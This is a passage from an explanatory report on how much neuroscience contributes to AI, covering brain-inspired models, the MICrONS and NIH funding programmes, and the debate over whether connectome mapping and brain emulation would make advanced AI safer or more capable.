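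Neuroscience may still have contributed something to HRM. Wang and colleagues also gave a biological motive for deep supervision, the part that mattered most, citing evidence that brain rhythms control when learning takes place. However, machine learning researchers had been using forms of deep supervision since at least 2014, and the technique needs no knowledge of brain rhythms.

### Brain-inspired language models

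A brain-inspired language model would matter more to the AI industry than puzzle solvers, which are a special case. A fair test of one needs a matched baseline, which is an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. Without that baseline, a good result might come from the data or the amount of computation.

The Dragon Hatchling, which the company Pathway published in 2025, compares a brain-inspired language model with transformers based on GPT-2, OpenAI's design from 2019. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues built the model as a network of neuron-like units that interact only with the units they connect to. While the model reads, the connection between two units strengthens if they are active together, as in Hebb's theory of learning, and these temporary changes serve as its working memory. Only about 5% of the units are active at any moment. At sizes from 10 million to 1 billion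 weights, the model performed about as well as transformers of the same size trained on the same data.

That is a better result than most brain-inspired designs achieve, but it gives a company little reason to switch, because GPT-2's design was six years old by then and developers had since improved the transformer considerably. Pathway's stronger argument is that the model is easier to interpret, because particular connections strengthen when it processes particular concepts. If that holds in larger models, the contribution would be to understanding AI systems rather than to their capability.

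Google researchers reported a gain in *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025). They compared today's language models to patients with a form of amnesia who remember their distant past but can't form new lasting memories. Their model, Hope, has groups of weights that update at different speeds, which they relate to the different frequencies of brain waves. With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), Hope averaged about 57% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with about 52% for an improved transformer.

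A claim about capability needs evidence like this five-point advantage over a matched baseline. But Titans, an earlier Google model without the full range of update speeds, came within a point of Hope. Titans also draws on psychology. It stores more about surprising inputs, on the grounds that people remember events that violate their expectations, but it measures surprise by the size of a gradient, which is ordinary machine learning mathematics. Both models are far smaller than commercial ones, and a gain at one size may grow, shrink or disappear at another, as the comparison between LSTMs and transformers showed.

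SpikingBrain, from a group led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, shows how much can go wrong without a matched baseline. Biological neurons communicate in brief pulses, or spikes, and stay silent most of the time. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) converted the activity in a language model with 7 billion weights into spike counts, about 69% of which were zero. They reported that the model, trained on about 2% of the usual amount of data, began answering more than 100 times faster than a standard one when given a text of 4 million tokens.

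SpikingBrain needed less data because the team started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an existing transformer from the Chinese company Alibaba, and so kept much of what Qwen had already learned. It retained roughly 90% of Qwen's performance. Its speed most likely came from a more efficient form of attention, in which computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. The spikes would save energy mainly on neuromorphic hardware, chips that imitate features of nervous systems, but the team used conventional graphics processors.

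### Neuroscience as a check on algorithms

Gershman suggests that neuroscience may be more useful to AI for checking algorithms than for supplying them. If neuroscientists found an algorithm in the brain after engineers had invented it, as happened with temporal-difference learning, engineers would have more reason to trust it, because evolution had produced the same solution to a similar problem.

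The check is useful only to the extent that the two discoveries were independent. Distributional reinforcement learning is a doubtful case because the algorithm gave researchers a reason to look for the pattern they then found in dopamine neurons.

Wang and colleagues found that activity in HRM's slow module varied along about three times as many independent directions as activity in its fast module. They compared this with a similar difference between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex. HRM had therefore passed a check of this kind, but ARC Prize found that an ordinary transformer did nearly as well. A feature's resemblance to the brain doesn't establish that it improves performance. A harder test would be to have neuroscientists predict which of several untried algorithms will work best, and then train them all.

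A second commentary on Duarte's analysis in The Transmitter makes a good case that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence, and suggests tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields. The sociologist Robert Merton called one cause of such undercounting "obliteration by incorporation", in which people stop citing the source of an idea because it has become so familiar.

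Each layer of the 2017 transformer uses a function that turns negative numbers into zero, and Vaswani and colleagues gave no reference for it. Fukushima had already used the function in the neocognitron, and *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) helped make it standard. Glorot and colleagues argued that it was closer to real neurons than the alternatives, partly because only about 1% to 4% of the brain's neurons are active at once and the function likewise leaves many units at zero. A citation count would miss this contribution from neuroscience. Its counterfactual effect may still be small, because the function is so simple that engineers would probably have tried it anyway.

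Tracking people rather than papers would catch more of these cases, but it would bias the estimate upward instead of downward. Counting everything that trained neuroscientists do in AI would treat their programming and mathematics as contributions from neuroscience.

The undercount also matters less for funding decisions than for history. Grants made now cannot change what AI absorbed decades ago, and recent ideas from neuroscience have had less time to become too familiar to cite. The scarcity of recent ideas credited to neuroscience is therefore fair evidence that AI is currently taking little from the field, at least in published work. It is weaker evidence about the next decade, because much more detailed recordings and maps of brains could lead to kinds of ideas that earlier data could not.

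## Who pays for neuroscience meant to improve AI

Detailed recordings and maps of brains are expensive, and the US government has paid for several projects whose stated aims include better AI. MICrONS has the clearest record of these and reportedly cost $100 million. It produced a highly detailed map of a piece of mouse brain, but has so far led to only modest gains in machine learning. Other spending is harder to add up because better AI is usually one aim among several and rarely has its own budget.

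### The NIH topic and the workshops before it

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's main funder of medical research, and its BRAIN Initiative funds new ways to study the brain. On 24 February 2026, NIH invited proposals for NeuroAI projects (*BRAIN Initiative*, 2026). Each project must exchange knowledge between the two fields, so that "biological principles inform brain-inspired computing architectures" and computational tools help explain the brain. NIH therefore expects these projects to contribute to computing, although its main purpose is to improve human health.

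The invitation covers three kinds of NeuroAI research:

- computer models of biological mechanisms that researchers can interpret
- neuromorphic hardware that uses little energy and adapts to individual differences, for research and health monitoring
- studies of how brain, body and environment together produce intelligent behaviour

NIH also wants to link its separate brain databases into one system that AI can search for patterns.

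NIH calls this a Highlighted Topic, which tells researchers what its institutes are interested in but is not itself a funding notice. Researchers apply through NIH's general grant programmes. The topic expires on 29 September 2027 and has no stated budget, although the institute for neurological disorders may set some money aside if it has enough funds and good applications. Anyone who wants to know what NIH spent on the topic will probably have to identify the grants one by one. Projects that began under it have had little time to produce anything an AI developer could use.

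The topic followed more than a year of preparation. NIH held a two-day workshop on NeuroAI in November 2024, according to *The role of neuromorphic principles in the future of biomedicine and healthcare* (Hwang, Falcone and colleagues, 2026). In August 2025, BRAIN Initiative director John Ngai publicly introduced a "NeuroAI Innovation Domain" as part of the initiative's future research plans.

In the same week, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across most of science and engineering, held its own workshop for about seventy researchers and programme managers. Fellous and colleagues published the participants' list of the field's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. These are the main points:

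| Heading | What the participants listed |
|---|---|
| Strengths | Plenty of data on brains and behaviour; several possible funders, including NSF, NIH, the Defense Department, foundations and companies; unsolved problems in AI that neuroscience might help with, such as energy use |
| Weaknesses | Little mathematical theory; too few success stories, or too few visible ones; expensive hardware; AI researchers who mostly do not care about neuroscience |
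| Opportunities | Uses in medicine, robotics and space; new computing hardware; a chance to "leapfrog" today's language models |
| Threats | Companies with far more money than universities; current AI methods that leave no room for others; too few young researchers with the right mix of skills; misuse of AI to spread false information or to attack privacy and security |

The complaint about success stories fits the citation and ablation evidence, which also suggests that AI has taken little from recent neuroscience. The participants listed leapfrogging today's models as an opportunity. Their concerns about AI itself were mostly about misuse, and they did not list a sudden jump in capability as a threat. In a separate list, students and postdocs named weak attention to safety in grant decisions as one of the field's weaknesses.

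### What MICrONS set out to do

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for US intelligence agencies. In January 2015, it called for proposals for its Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks programme, according to IARPA's *MICrONS*. The programme aimed to "revolutionize machine learning by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain", according to IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)*. IARPA wanted algorithms that could learn a new category from one example, sort data into groups without labels, and break a scene into its parts. It hoped they would recognise patterns as well as human analysts do.

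The $100 million total comes from press reports, including Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* and a 2025 article by GeekWire. The awards that recipients announced come to about $59 million:

- Harvard received over $28 million, according to Harvard SEAS's *New ‘moonshot’ effort to understand the brain brings artificial intelligence closer to reality*.
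- The Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, received $18.7 million.
- Carnegie Mellon University received $12 million over five years, as Spice reported for the university.

This sum leaves out later NIH support and the shares of Baylor College of Medicine and Princeton University, which did much of the work.

### The map of mouse cortex

The main results appeared in April 2025. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception in the mouse brain* describes ten papers based on more than seven years of work by over 150 scientists. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) explains how the teams made the map.

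Researchers at Baylor recorded the activity of about 76,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse, on a treadmill, watched film clips, sports videos and artificial patterns. They then sent the mouse to the Allen Institute, where researchers removed the same cubic millimetre of brain and cut it into nearly 28,000 slices, each 40 nanometres thick. Staff supervised the cutting in shifts around the clock for 12 days, because losing several slices in a row would have ruined the map. Five electron microscopes took about six months to photograph the slices. Princeton researchers then aligned the images and traced the cells with convolutional networks, so the project used AI as well as aiming to improve it. The map contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses, and it links many of the cells to their recorded activity.

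The findings Bae and colleagues list are about the brain. For example, the researchers confirmed that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to one another, and found that this holds across layers and visual areas.

The paper that sounds closest to AI is Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. The researchers trained a neural network to predict how neurons respond to video, using more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. They could then adapt it to a new mouse with less than 30 minutes of recordings, whereas a model trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour to predict as well. The network combines convolution with LSTM, and the idea of pre-training on a large pool of data came from language and image models, so the paper applied ideas from AI to neuroscience.

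### Did machine learning improve?

IARPA's *MICrONS* (2022), a two-page summary of the programme, states that the programme first showed in mid-2019 that an algorithm informed by the brain could beat the state of the art, and that the final algorithms coped better with noise in difficult images. This is a much narrower result than human-like learning from single examples.

IARPA does not name the 2019 algorithm. The likeliest candidate is the one in Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, because IARPA funded the work and several of its authors also worked on the map. They showed mice 5,100 grey photographs and recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex. For each pair of photographs, they worked out how similar the neurons' responses were, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then trained a convolutional network to classify other images,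 with an extra penalty if it did not see the same similarities as the mice:

L = L_task + α[arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_mouse)]²

L_task is the ordinary loss, S is the similarity of the two photographs, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Arctanh stretches differences near the ends of the scale. If two photographs have a similarity of 0.8 for the mice but only 0.2 for the network, the square of the expression in brackets is 0.80. If the network's similarity rises to 0.7, the square falls to 0.05.

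The network classified about 50% of the test images correctly when they had the heaviest noise added, compared with about 20% for the same network without the penalty. Using scrambled similarities, or similarities from another artificial network, helped less. The raw recordings were too noisy to give the same benefit, so the team first trained a model to predict the neurons' responses and used its predictions instead.

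Li and colleagues also tested adversarial attacks, tiny changes to an image chosen to make a network misclassify it. On one measure, the smallest change that fooled the network was typically 0.0034 with the mouse data and 0.0025 without it. Adversarial training, an existing defence that trains the network on such attacks, reached 0.029, more than eight times better, but it takes a lot of computation and protects poorly against types of attack it was not designed for. The mouse data therefore improved on ordinary networks, but "state of the art" overstates the result. The result used only recordings of neural activity, not the wiring map.

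Five years later, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, got the same benefit without mouse data. They noticed that the similarities from the mouse model had a correlation of 0.83 with a simple comparison of the photographs' pixels. They kept the penalty but replaced the mouse similarities with a rule. The target is about 1 if the pixel similarity of two photographs is above 0.8, about −1 if it is below −0.8, and 0 otherwise. Networks trained this way matched the ones trained on mouse data, though neither kind resisted an attack called SimBA.

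This lowers the estimate of what the recordings contributed, but not to zero. Attias and colleagues started from Li and colleagues' penalty, and they might never have tried their rule if the mouse experiment had not worked first. The way of comparing similarities also came from neuroscience. Without the recordings, the method, which takes little compute but works less well than the best defences, would probably have arrived later.

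Data from other parts of the brain may be harder to replace. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to match activity in the human visual system. Networks that matched higher areas, which respond to more complex features, resisted adversarial attacks better than networks that matched the primary visual cortex. Networks trained with brain activity paired with the wrong images did not get the same benefit.

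Brain data may help by teaching a network to rely on coarse shapes instead of fine detail, as the pixel rule also does. But when Shao and colleagues trained networks directly to rely on coarse information, resistance to attacks improved only modestly, even though this training changed the networks' reliance on it far more than brain data had. Higher visual areas therefore seem to provide something useful that nobody has yet reduced to a simple rule. These brain data came from people, not from MICrONS.

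In 2025 the programme's supporters mostly praised what it had done for neuroscience. David Markowitz, who had managed it at IARPA, told the Allen Institute that the programme had created the first platform for studying brain structure and function together at the scale needed to understand intelligence. In the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, Ngai wrote that the answer to whether brains can teach us to improve AI was now closer to "yes", but he expected the benefit to AI models to come later.

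He may be right, since the recordings from the cat's visual cortex also took about two decades to influence AI. Tools from MICrONS have already helped other researchers map the whole brain of a fly, and NIH is now funding work towards a map of an entire mouse brain, which is about 500 times larger than the MICrONS sample. So far, however, the programme has contributed much less to machine learning than IARPA hoped.

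### Other countries and private funders

The European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, supported neuromorphic computers as well as brain research. Scientists can use two of these machines, SpiNNaker in Manchester and BrainScaleS in Heidelberg, but companies still train leading language models on conventional chips. China's national brain project makes brain-inspired computing a goal alongside basic neuroscience and the treatment of brain disease. In the UK, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds work on much cheaper AI hardware under the heading "Nature Computes Better".

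The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy, supports Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence together. Private investors have backed Unconventional AI, which was founded in 2025 and wants to build computers that come closer to the brain's energy efficiency. They have also backed Flapping Airplanes, which launched in 2026 and is trying to train AI on much less data. Its founders cite the human brain as evidence that this is possible. Companies like these can keep their methods secret, so outsiders may not find out if they borrow something important from neuroscience.

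### The case for spending more

The best-known argument for public money comes from a 2022 paper by Zador and colleagues, whose 27 authors include several leading AI researchers. They argue that AI lacks abilities that even simple animals have, such as moving through an unfamiliar place and handling objects. These abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so studying animals should be faster than starting from nothing. Zador and colleagues also think that abstract reasoning builds on these older skills, so AI that could match a mouse would be much closer to matching a person.

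To measure progress, they propose an "embodied Turing test". Alan Turing's original test was whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. In the new version, an artificial animal has to behave like a real one, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, or an artificial squirrel jump through trees. Researchers would start with simple animals such as worms and work up through flies, fish and rodents to primates, mostly in simulation.

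Energy use is also part of their case. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. That much electricity would power a brain for about 5,700 years.

They ask for money to train researchers in both fields, build a shared computing platform comparable to a particle accelerator or a large telescope, and do basic research on how brains compute. They complain that US agencies support AI mainly through side programmes, each with its own goals, and suggest that the country might need a new agency.

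Critics often reply that engineers do not study birds to build better planes. Zador and colleagues answer that early aviators did, and that planes do not need to do what birds do. An engineer who wanted a machine to fly through a dense forest and land on a branch would have good reason to study birds. This argument is persuasive for robots but less so for language models, which have improved greatly without much new neuroscience.

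The 2022 paper described language models as very poor at some kinds of reasoning. The 2026 paper by Zador and colleagues, which came out of the NSF workshop, acknowledges that these models now solve open problems in mathematics. It concentrates on three remaining gaps: AI struggles with the physical world, most systems stop learning once training ends, and they need too much energy and data. It also presents the research as insurance. Because almost all investment goes into one type of system, it argues, someone should be developing alternatives, whether current methods stall in three years or in fifteen. That argument doesn't depend on predicting when progress will slow, but it does not establish that neuroscience is the best place to look for alternatives.

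Many of the people making this case would also receive the money. The 2022 paper had at least four authors who had worked on MICrONS: Andreas Tolias at Baylor, and Anthony Zador, Alexei Koulakov and Adam Marblestone, whom the Wyss Institute named as members of a Harvard-led team. Their experience is a reason to take their judgement seriously, but the paper would have been stronger if it had discussed what MICrONS had and had not delivered for machine learning.

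### Capability, energy and medicine

Funders give three main reasons for this research, and a single programme often has more than one:

| Programme or proposal | AI capability | Energy efficiency | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICrONS | Main aim | Not a stated aim | Not a stated aim |
| NIH topic of 2026 | Part of the aim, through brain-inspired computing | One of three research directions | Overall purpose |
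| NIH and NSF neuromorphic workshop, October 2024 | Not a main aim | A means to better medical devices | Main aim |
| Zador and colleagues' 2022 proposal | Main aim | Second aim | Not a main aim |

Medical funding usually has the weakest connection to advanced AI. The October 2024 workshop that Hwang and colleagues describe was about devices such as implants that control epilepsy. Some run for four years on a battery but have so little processing power that they typically save only five minutes of continuous data a day, from a few channels. A neuromorphic chip could let them do more with the same battery. Speakers said such chips had not yet been shown to be better for patients than ordinary digital ones.

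Energy efficiency is much harder to separate from capability. A data centre with a fixed supply of electricity can do twice as many calculations if each one needs half as much energy. Its owner could use the saving to cut the electricity bill or train a larger model. Neuromorphic chips have not made this choice practical for large models. In 2022 Zador and colleagues wrote that the chips used less energy than conventional ones but were far less useful, partly because networks on them were hard to train.

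A funder wanting to support medicine without advancing AI could favour devices for particular patients over general methods for training networks. The NIH topic makes this difficult because it requires researchers to contribute to brain-inspired computing even when their project's purpose is medical.

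## Whether brain research makes advanced AI safer or more dangerous

Some AI safety researchers want funders to pay for more brain research, because they think it could show how to build AI that treats people well. Others want less of certain kinds, because they think the same work would mostly make AI more powerful. Both groups accept differential technology development, the policy of speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it, but they disagree about whether brain research reduces risk or increases it.

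Suppose a dangerous kind of AI is ten years away and a reliable way to control it is twelve years away, which leaves a gap of 24 months. A project that brings the control method forward by a year and the AI forward by two months cuts the gap to 14 months. A project that brings the AI forward by a year and the control method forward by two months widens it to 34 months. The policy therefore has to be applied to individual projects rather than to neuroscience as a whole. Two laboratories with the same microscopes could have opposite effects on the gap, so a funder has to judge what each project would reveal, who would use it first and whether someone else would soon have found it anyway.

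Even the better project takes two months away from everyone working on other safety problems. People who mainly want to delay advanced AI, rather than prepare for it, give this loss more weight.

### Byrnes's case for mapping connectomes

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that better connectome mapping would, on balance, improve the chances of a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of things a human mind can. His argument depends on dividing the brain into two systems. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) summarises this division for neuroscientists.

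The learning system includes the cortex, the cerebellum and much of the striatum. Byrnes estimates that it makes up about 96% of the brain. It acquires nearly all its knowledge during the animal's life. The steering system is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes build its circuits, which produce innate drives such as hunger and the need for company. The steering system also sends rewards and other training signals to the learning system. In machine learning terms, the steering system calculates the reward that trains the learning system.

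Byrnes expects AI developers to work out the learning system with or without connectomes. Nearly all the neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms already study that system, and the cortex has a similar structure throughout, so one good theory could explain most of it. These researchers ask how a reward changes what an animal does next, but few ask how the brain decides that company is rewarding. Byrnes thinks human kindness starts with the circuits in the steering system that do this. If developers understand learning first, they may be able to build a powerful AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone. He therefore wants researchers to understand the steering system as soon as possible and the cortex as late as possible.

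Byrnes thinks connectomes would help with that order. In the cortex, the connections mostly reflect what one animal has learned, so a map is like a file of trained weights without the program that trained them. The steering system has a few thousand small groups of neurons with specialised jobs, and their wiring gives direct clues to what those jobs are. He estimates that researchers carefully describe about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, describing the whole system would take centuries. A connectome would show which groups to study first, though researchers would still have to do that work.

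### How well the premises hold up

The record so far supports Byrnes's claim that wiring reveals little about how the cortex learns, since the best-known machine learning gain from MICrONS did not use the map. Future maps may reveal more. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue so that synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. Researchers can also label up to 20 kinds of molecule in the same tissue, including the receptors that receive chemical signals. Molecules at a synapse help determine how it changes, so these maps could show AI developers more about learning than MICrONS did. The same labels would make maps of the hypothalamus more useful, so better technology could increase both the benefit and the risk.

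It is also uncertain how much wiring alone would explain about the steering system. Researchers published the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, in 1986, but nobody has yet simulated the whole animal faithfully. Mineault and colleagues report that signals in the worm do not always travel as its wiring predicts, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. They say nobody knows how much this matters in larger animals. It may well matter most in the hypothalamus, which uses many such chemicals. Byrnes accepts that researchers would need follow-up experiments and, ideally, molecular data.

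Songbirds show another limit on what a map of the brain's steering system could reveal. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, and while it practises, its dopamine neurons fire more when a note sounds better than expected. The areas of the cortex that learned the tutor's song work out how good each note is, so part of what the bird finds rewarding is stored in its learning system. The same is probably true of much of human morality. This is compatible with Byrnes's theory, but it means that even a complete map of the steering system would show only the starting point of human values.

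The animal brains that researchers can map soon may also be poor guides to human social drives. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, a proposal from the US think tank IFP, Marblestone and Payne ask Congress for $150 million over five years to map five small brains. These would come from a male mouse, a female mouse, a pair-bonding prairie vole, a territorial tree shrew, and a naked mole-rat, which lives in highly cooperative colonies. They hope that comparing the brains will reveal circuits that could guide the design of rewards for AI. Byrnes supports this kind of mapping, but he suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

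The plan could also advance AI capabilities. Marblestone and Payne offer the maps as a template for energy-efficient neuromorphic chips, and the plan's final year includes a workshop on such spin-offs. Both have an interest in the outcome, since Payne leads E11 Bio, which develops the mapping technology, and Marblestone co-founded the organisation that set up E11 Bio.

### The case against emulating brains

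A whole brain emulation would be a program that reproduces a human brain closely enough to think and act as a person does, over years as well as seconds. Its supporters see it as a safer route to AGI. Mineault and colleagues list three reasons that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014: people would understand an emulation better than an unfamiliar kind of AI, it would inherit human motives, and the scanning equipment it needs would give the world plenty of warning. They also point out weaknesses in each reason. For example, an emulation might think too fast for people to follow, and human motives include aggression and a desire for power.

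Opponents of emulation research accept that a finished emulation could be very useful. They object to what researchers would produce on the way:

1. An emulation needs many components, from the firing of neurons to the slow chemical changes behind learning, and some are much easier to copy than others.
2. Researchers will therefore have partial emulations long before they have a whole one.
3. Some partial emulations will contain what makes brains intelligent without everything that makes people humane.
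4. Researchers will use machine learning to fill the gaps, which improves performance more than it improves the likeness to a human.
5. AI companies can take the parts that work, enlarge them and train them for other purposes.
6. The research therefore does harm until it succeeds completely, and most projects will stop before then.

Suppose a team simulates the cortex of a mouse, including how it learns. The team may plan to move on to a monkey, but a company could make the simulated mouse cortex a thousand times larger and train it on text.

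The state of the field supports the first two steps. According to the memo, scientists understand fairly well how neurons respond over milliseconds, but not how synapses change over hours and days. Most simulations leave out the slower changes. The most advanced simulation of the worm moves like a worm but can't learn. The memo also supports the third step. Antidepressants and lack of sleep alter people's moods and memories through slow chemical processes, so an emulation that got those processes slightly wrong might be coherent but have a different personality.

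The same evidence suggests that the early stages are less dangerous. A simulated brain that can't learn is of little use to a company that already has a good language model. The danger begins when researchers discover how synapses change over longer periods, which is one of the hardest parts of the problem.

Byrnes largely agrees with the opponents about projects that aim at a complete human emulation, but not about connectomes. He argues that neuroscientists have already published so much about the cortex that another map would add little. One leading opponent finds this partly convincing, but still expects a published mouse connectome to make partial emulations easier to build.

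Other replies are weaker. Some supporters suggest keeping the work in a single secret project, but a project that needs many specialists over many years would struggle to stop departing staff from taking ideas with them. Others point out that AI developers can inspect every number in a language model and still lack a theory of how it thinks, so copying a brain need not reveal its algorithms. That is a fair point about theory, but companies can enlarge and retrain a working component without understanding why it works, as they have done with transformers.

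A more serious reply is that AI companies are improving their systems so quickly without brain research that anything they took from it would hardly matter. Opponents answer that there would then be little reason to build emulations unless they could do something important that AI can't, and in that case partial emulations might give AI that ability first. This is a strong answer, but it overlooks uses that depend on an emulation being human, such as studying how a person's values develop.

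### Neuroscience proposals for AI safety

Mineault and colleagues prefer a different strategy, which is to copy particular features of the brain that seem useful for safety. They sort safety work into three kinds. Robustness means coping with unexpected inputs, specification means getting a system to do what people intended, and assurance means checking that it does. They say they favour proposals that would improve safety without greatly increasing capability. Judging by their aims, however, several of the eight proposals they review would probably do both:

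| Proposal | Hoped-for safety benefit | Likely effect on capability if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Copy how the senses represent the world | Vision that is harder to fool | Moderate: robots and cars need reliable vision too |
| Simulate animals' brains and bodies from recordings | AI that explores and acts as safely as animals do | Large: a possible route to highly capable AI |
| Simulate brains cell by cell | AI with human-like values | Large, but distant |
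| Build AI from modules based on theories of the mind | Parts that people can check separately | Large: the stated goal is AI that is both safer and more capable |
| Train AI on brain data | Concepts closer to human ones | Moderate: it should also help AI learn from few examples |
| Train AI in stages modelled on evolution | Built-in guardrails | Moderate: it also aims at better performance in new situations |
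| Work out what the brain rewards | Goals closer to human ones | Probably small: it concerns what AI pursues more than how well |
| Use neuroscience methods to study AI | Ways to detect and correct bad behaviour | Small and indirect |

A simulation in the same paper shows how closely robustness and capability can be linked. It tested whether copying a brain's internal activity could make a network harder to fool. A "teacher" network that already resisted adversarial attacks stood in for the brain. One group of student networks learned only the teacher's answers, while another also learned to match the teacher's internal activity. With the smallest set of training examples, the first group classified 45% of attacked inputs correctly and the second 62%. Adversarial training, the standard defence, reached 68%.

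Combining the two methods added at most one percentage point. Mineault and colleagues estimate that gaining one more point from adversarial training alone could take about twice as much computation. One could therefore describe the same result as a safer network or as a way to train one with less computation. In another test, with photographs, adding noise to the teacher's activity reduced the benefit and eventually removed it. Noise had also limited the usefulness of the raw mouse recordings.

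Neuroscience methods for studying AI have a better balance of safety benefits to risks. Neuroscientists have spent decades working out what individual cells and populations of cells do, and AI researchers can apply similar methods to artificial networks. Better understanding may eventually help engineers improve a system, but the immediate result is a way to inspect it. Inferring the brain's rewards is harder, because many reward systems could explain the same behaviour.

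### Whether any of this matters at the current pace of AI

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives rough estimates that suggest both the harm and the benefit are tiny. It calculates how much $100 million of emulation research would speed up AI as

acceleration = F₁ × F₂ × 365 days

F₁ is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, which the memo puts at 3%. F₂ is the $100 million divided by a year's worldwide spending on relevant neuroscience, or about 7%. The result is 0.8 days, with a range of 0.2 to 4. These numbers are guesses made with help from the AI model Claude, but they are consistent with the citation and ablation evidence that AI currently takes little from neuroscience.

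A small average effect can reflect a small chance of a large one. The high estimate includes a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea and speeds up AI by five years. A project that funds a tenth of one year's research would then have about a one in 500 chance of causing that speedup. A government worried about catastrophe might care more about that chance than about the average speedup of four days.

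The estimated benefit is just as small. The memo forecasts AGI within 20 years and probably within 10, while an optimistic expert forecast puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s. The memo estimates that even with AGI's help, an emulation would take at least another six months and probably more than a year. Running one would require 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips. Emulations would therefore matter mainly if they were useful for safety and governments paused AI long enough to build them, which the memo gives a 1% chance. It concludes that $100 million would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by about three in a million.

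AI advanced strongly in 2026 with little help from new neuroscience, which makes this view more convincing. Byrnes's 2023 argument also assumed that language models would level off before they transformed the world, leaving room for more brain-like AI, and this now looks less likely. He has also suggested that a basic human connectome might not exist until 2040 or 2050, so the safety benefit could come too late.

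But faster AI progress also makes brain data easier to collect and use. Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that correcting the map of a single mouse brain by hand would take 300,000 to a million person-years and account for more than 97% of the project's cost. AI is taking over that work, so useful safety findings and useful algorithms could both arrive sooner. Brain-based methods would also become more important if governments restricted conventional AI, because developers would have a reason to look for alternatives. The memo's conclusion is therefore most convincing for an ordinary grant at today's pace of AI progress, and less convincing for a large programme or a world with strict limits on AI.

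### Where the parties agree

The disagreements are narrower for some kinds of research than for others:

| Kind of research | Agreement about its effect | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Studying how the brain calculates social rewards | High: supporters and critics mostly consider it low-risk | Whether it would help enough, or soon enough, to make AI safer |
| Working out how the cortex learns | High: success would probably raise capability | Whether that is a reason to fund it or to avoid it, and whether AI still needs it |
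| Emulating a whole human brain | Moderate: Byrnes and the opponents expect research aimed at this to do harm by default | Whether the effect is large enough to matter, and whether a finished emulation would be safe |
| Using brain features or data to make AI more robust | Low: the same method can improve safety and performance | Whether it beats standard methods, and which effect is larger |
| Mapping whole connectomes | Lowest: Byrnes strongly supports it, and some opponents of emulation would rather not risk it | How much a map reveals about learning, and how much faster AI progress is worth accepting for a safety benefit |

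Better maps of small brains could settle part of the dispute about connectomes by showing whether wiring reveals more about drives or about learning. People would still disagree about how much delay is worth giving up. Byrnes thinks learning where human kindness comes from is worth a small risk of speeding up AI, while those who mainly want to delay AGI would reject that trade even if they accepted all his neuroscience.

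## What existing oversight would and would not notice

Supporters and opponents of brain emulation both expect that working out how the cortex learns would make AI more capable. Governments already review neuroscience grants, and some now review AI models, but they designed these reviews for other risks. Following a hypothetical grant from application to product shows which reviewers could notice its effect on AI.

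Suppose three American laboratories train mice to run one maze and then a second, while recording from thousands of neurons. The mice learn the second maze without forgetting the first, and the team works out how. Each time a connection helps to replay the first maze during rest, it becomes harder to change:

actual change = (1 − p) × usual change

The protection p starts at 0 and rises towards 1 with each replay. When p is 0.9, a connection changes only a tenth as much as it otherwise would. The team publishes the equation, and an AI company uses it to add new knowledge to a language model. To keep the model current, the company used to train it from scratch four times a year, using 100 units of computation each time, or 400 in all. Now it trains the model once a year and adds three updates of 10 units each, for a total of 130. This is a capability spillover, because research funded to explain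 memory reduced the computation needed to keep an AI system up to date by about two-thirds.

### Peer review at NIH

The team could apply to a BRAIN Initiative programme that NIH announced on 31 August 2026. It pays groups of three to six lead scientists to explain how circuits of neurons produce behaviour. NIH plans to spend up to $8 million a year on up to five awards. The suggested topics include how circuits change during learning. Every project must combine experiments with computer modelling, so the team is likely to write its findings as equations.

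Outside scientists score each application, and NIH tells them to use only the criteria in the announcement. They judge the importance of the problem, the researchers, the originality of the idea, the methods and the laboratories. One question is how success would improve scientific knowledge, technical capability or clinical practice, so a reviewer who foresaw the project's use in AI could give it a better score.

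Reviewers have no criterion for counting such an effect against a project. The questions about harm cover volunteers, animals, laboratory staff, the environment and dangerous pathogens. Applicants also have to discuss neuroethics "as appropriate", but NIH's examples are genetically modified monkeys and the consent of human volunteers.

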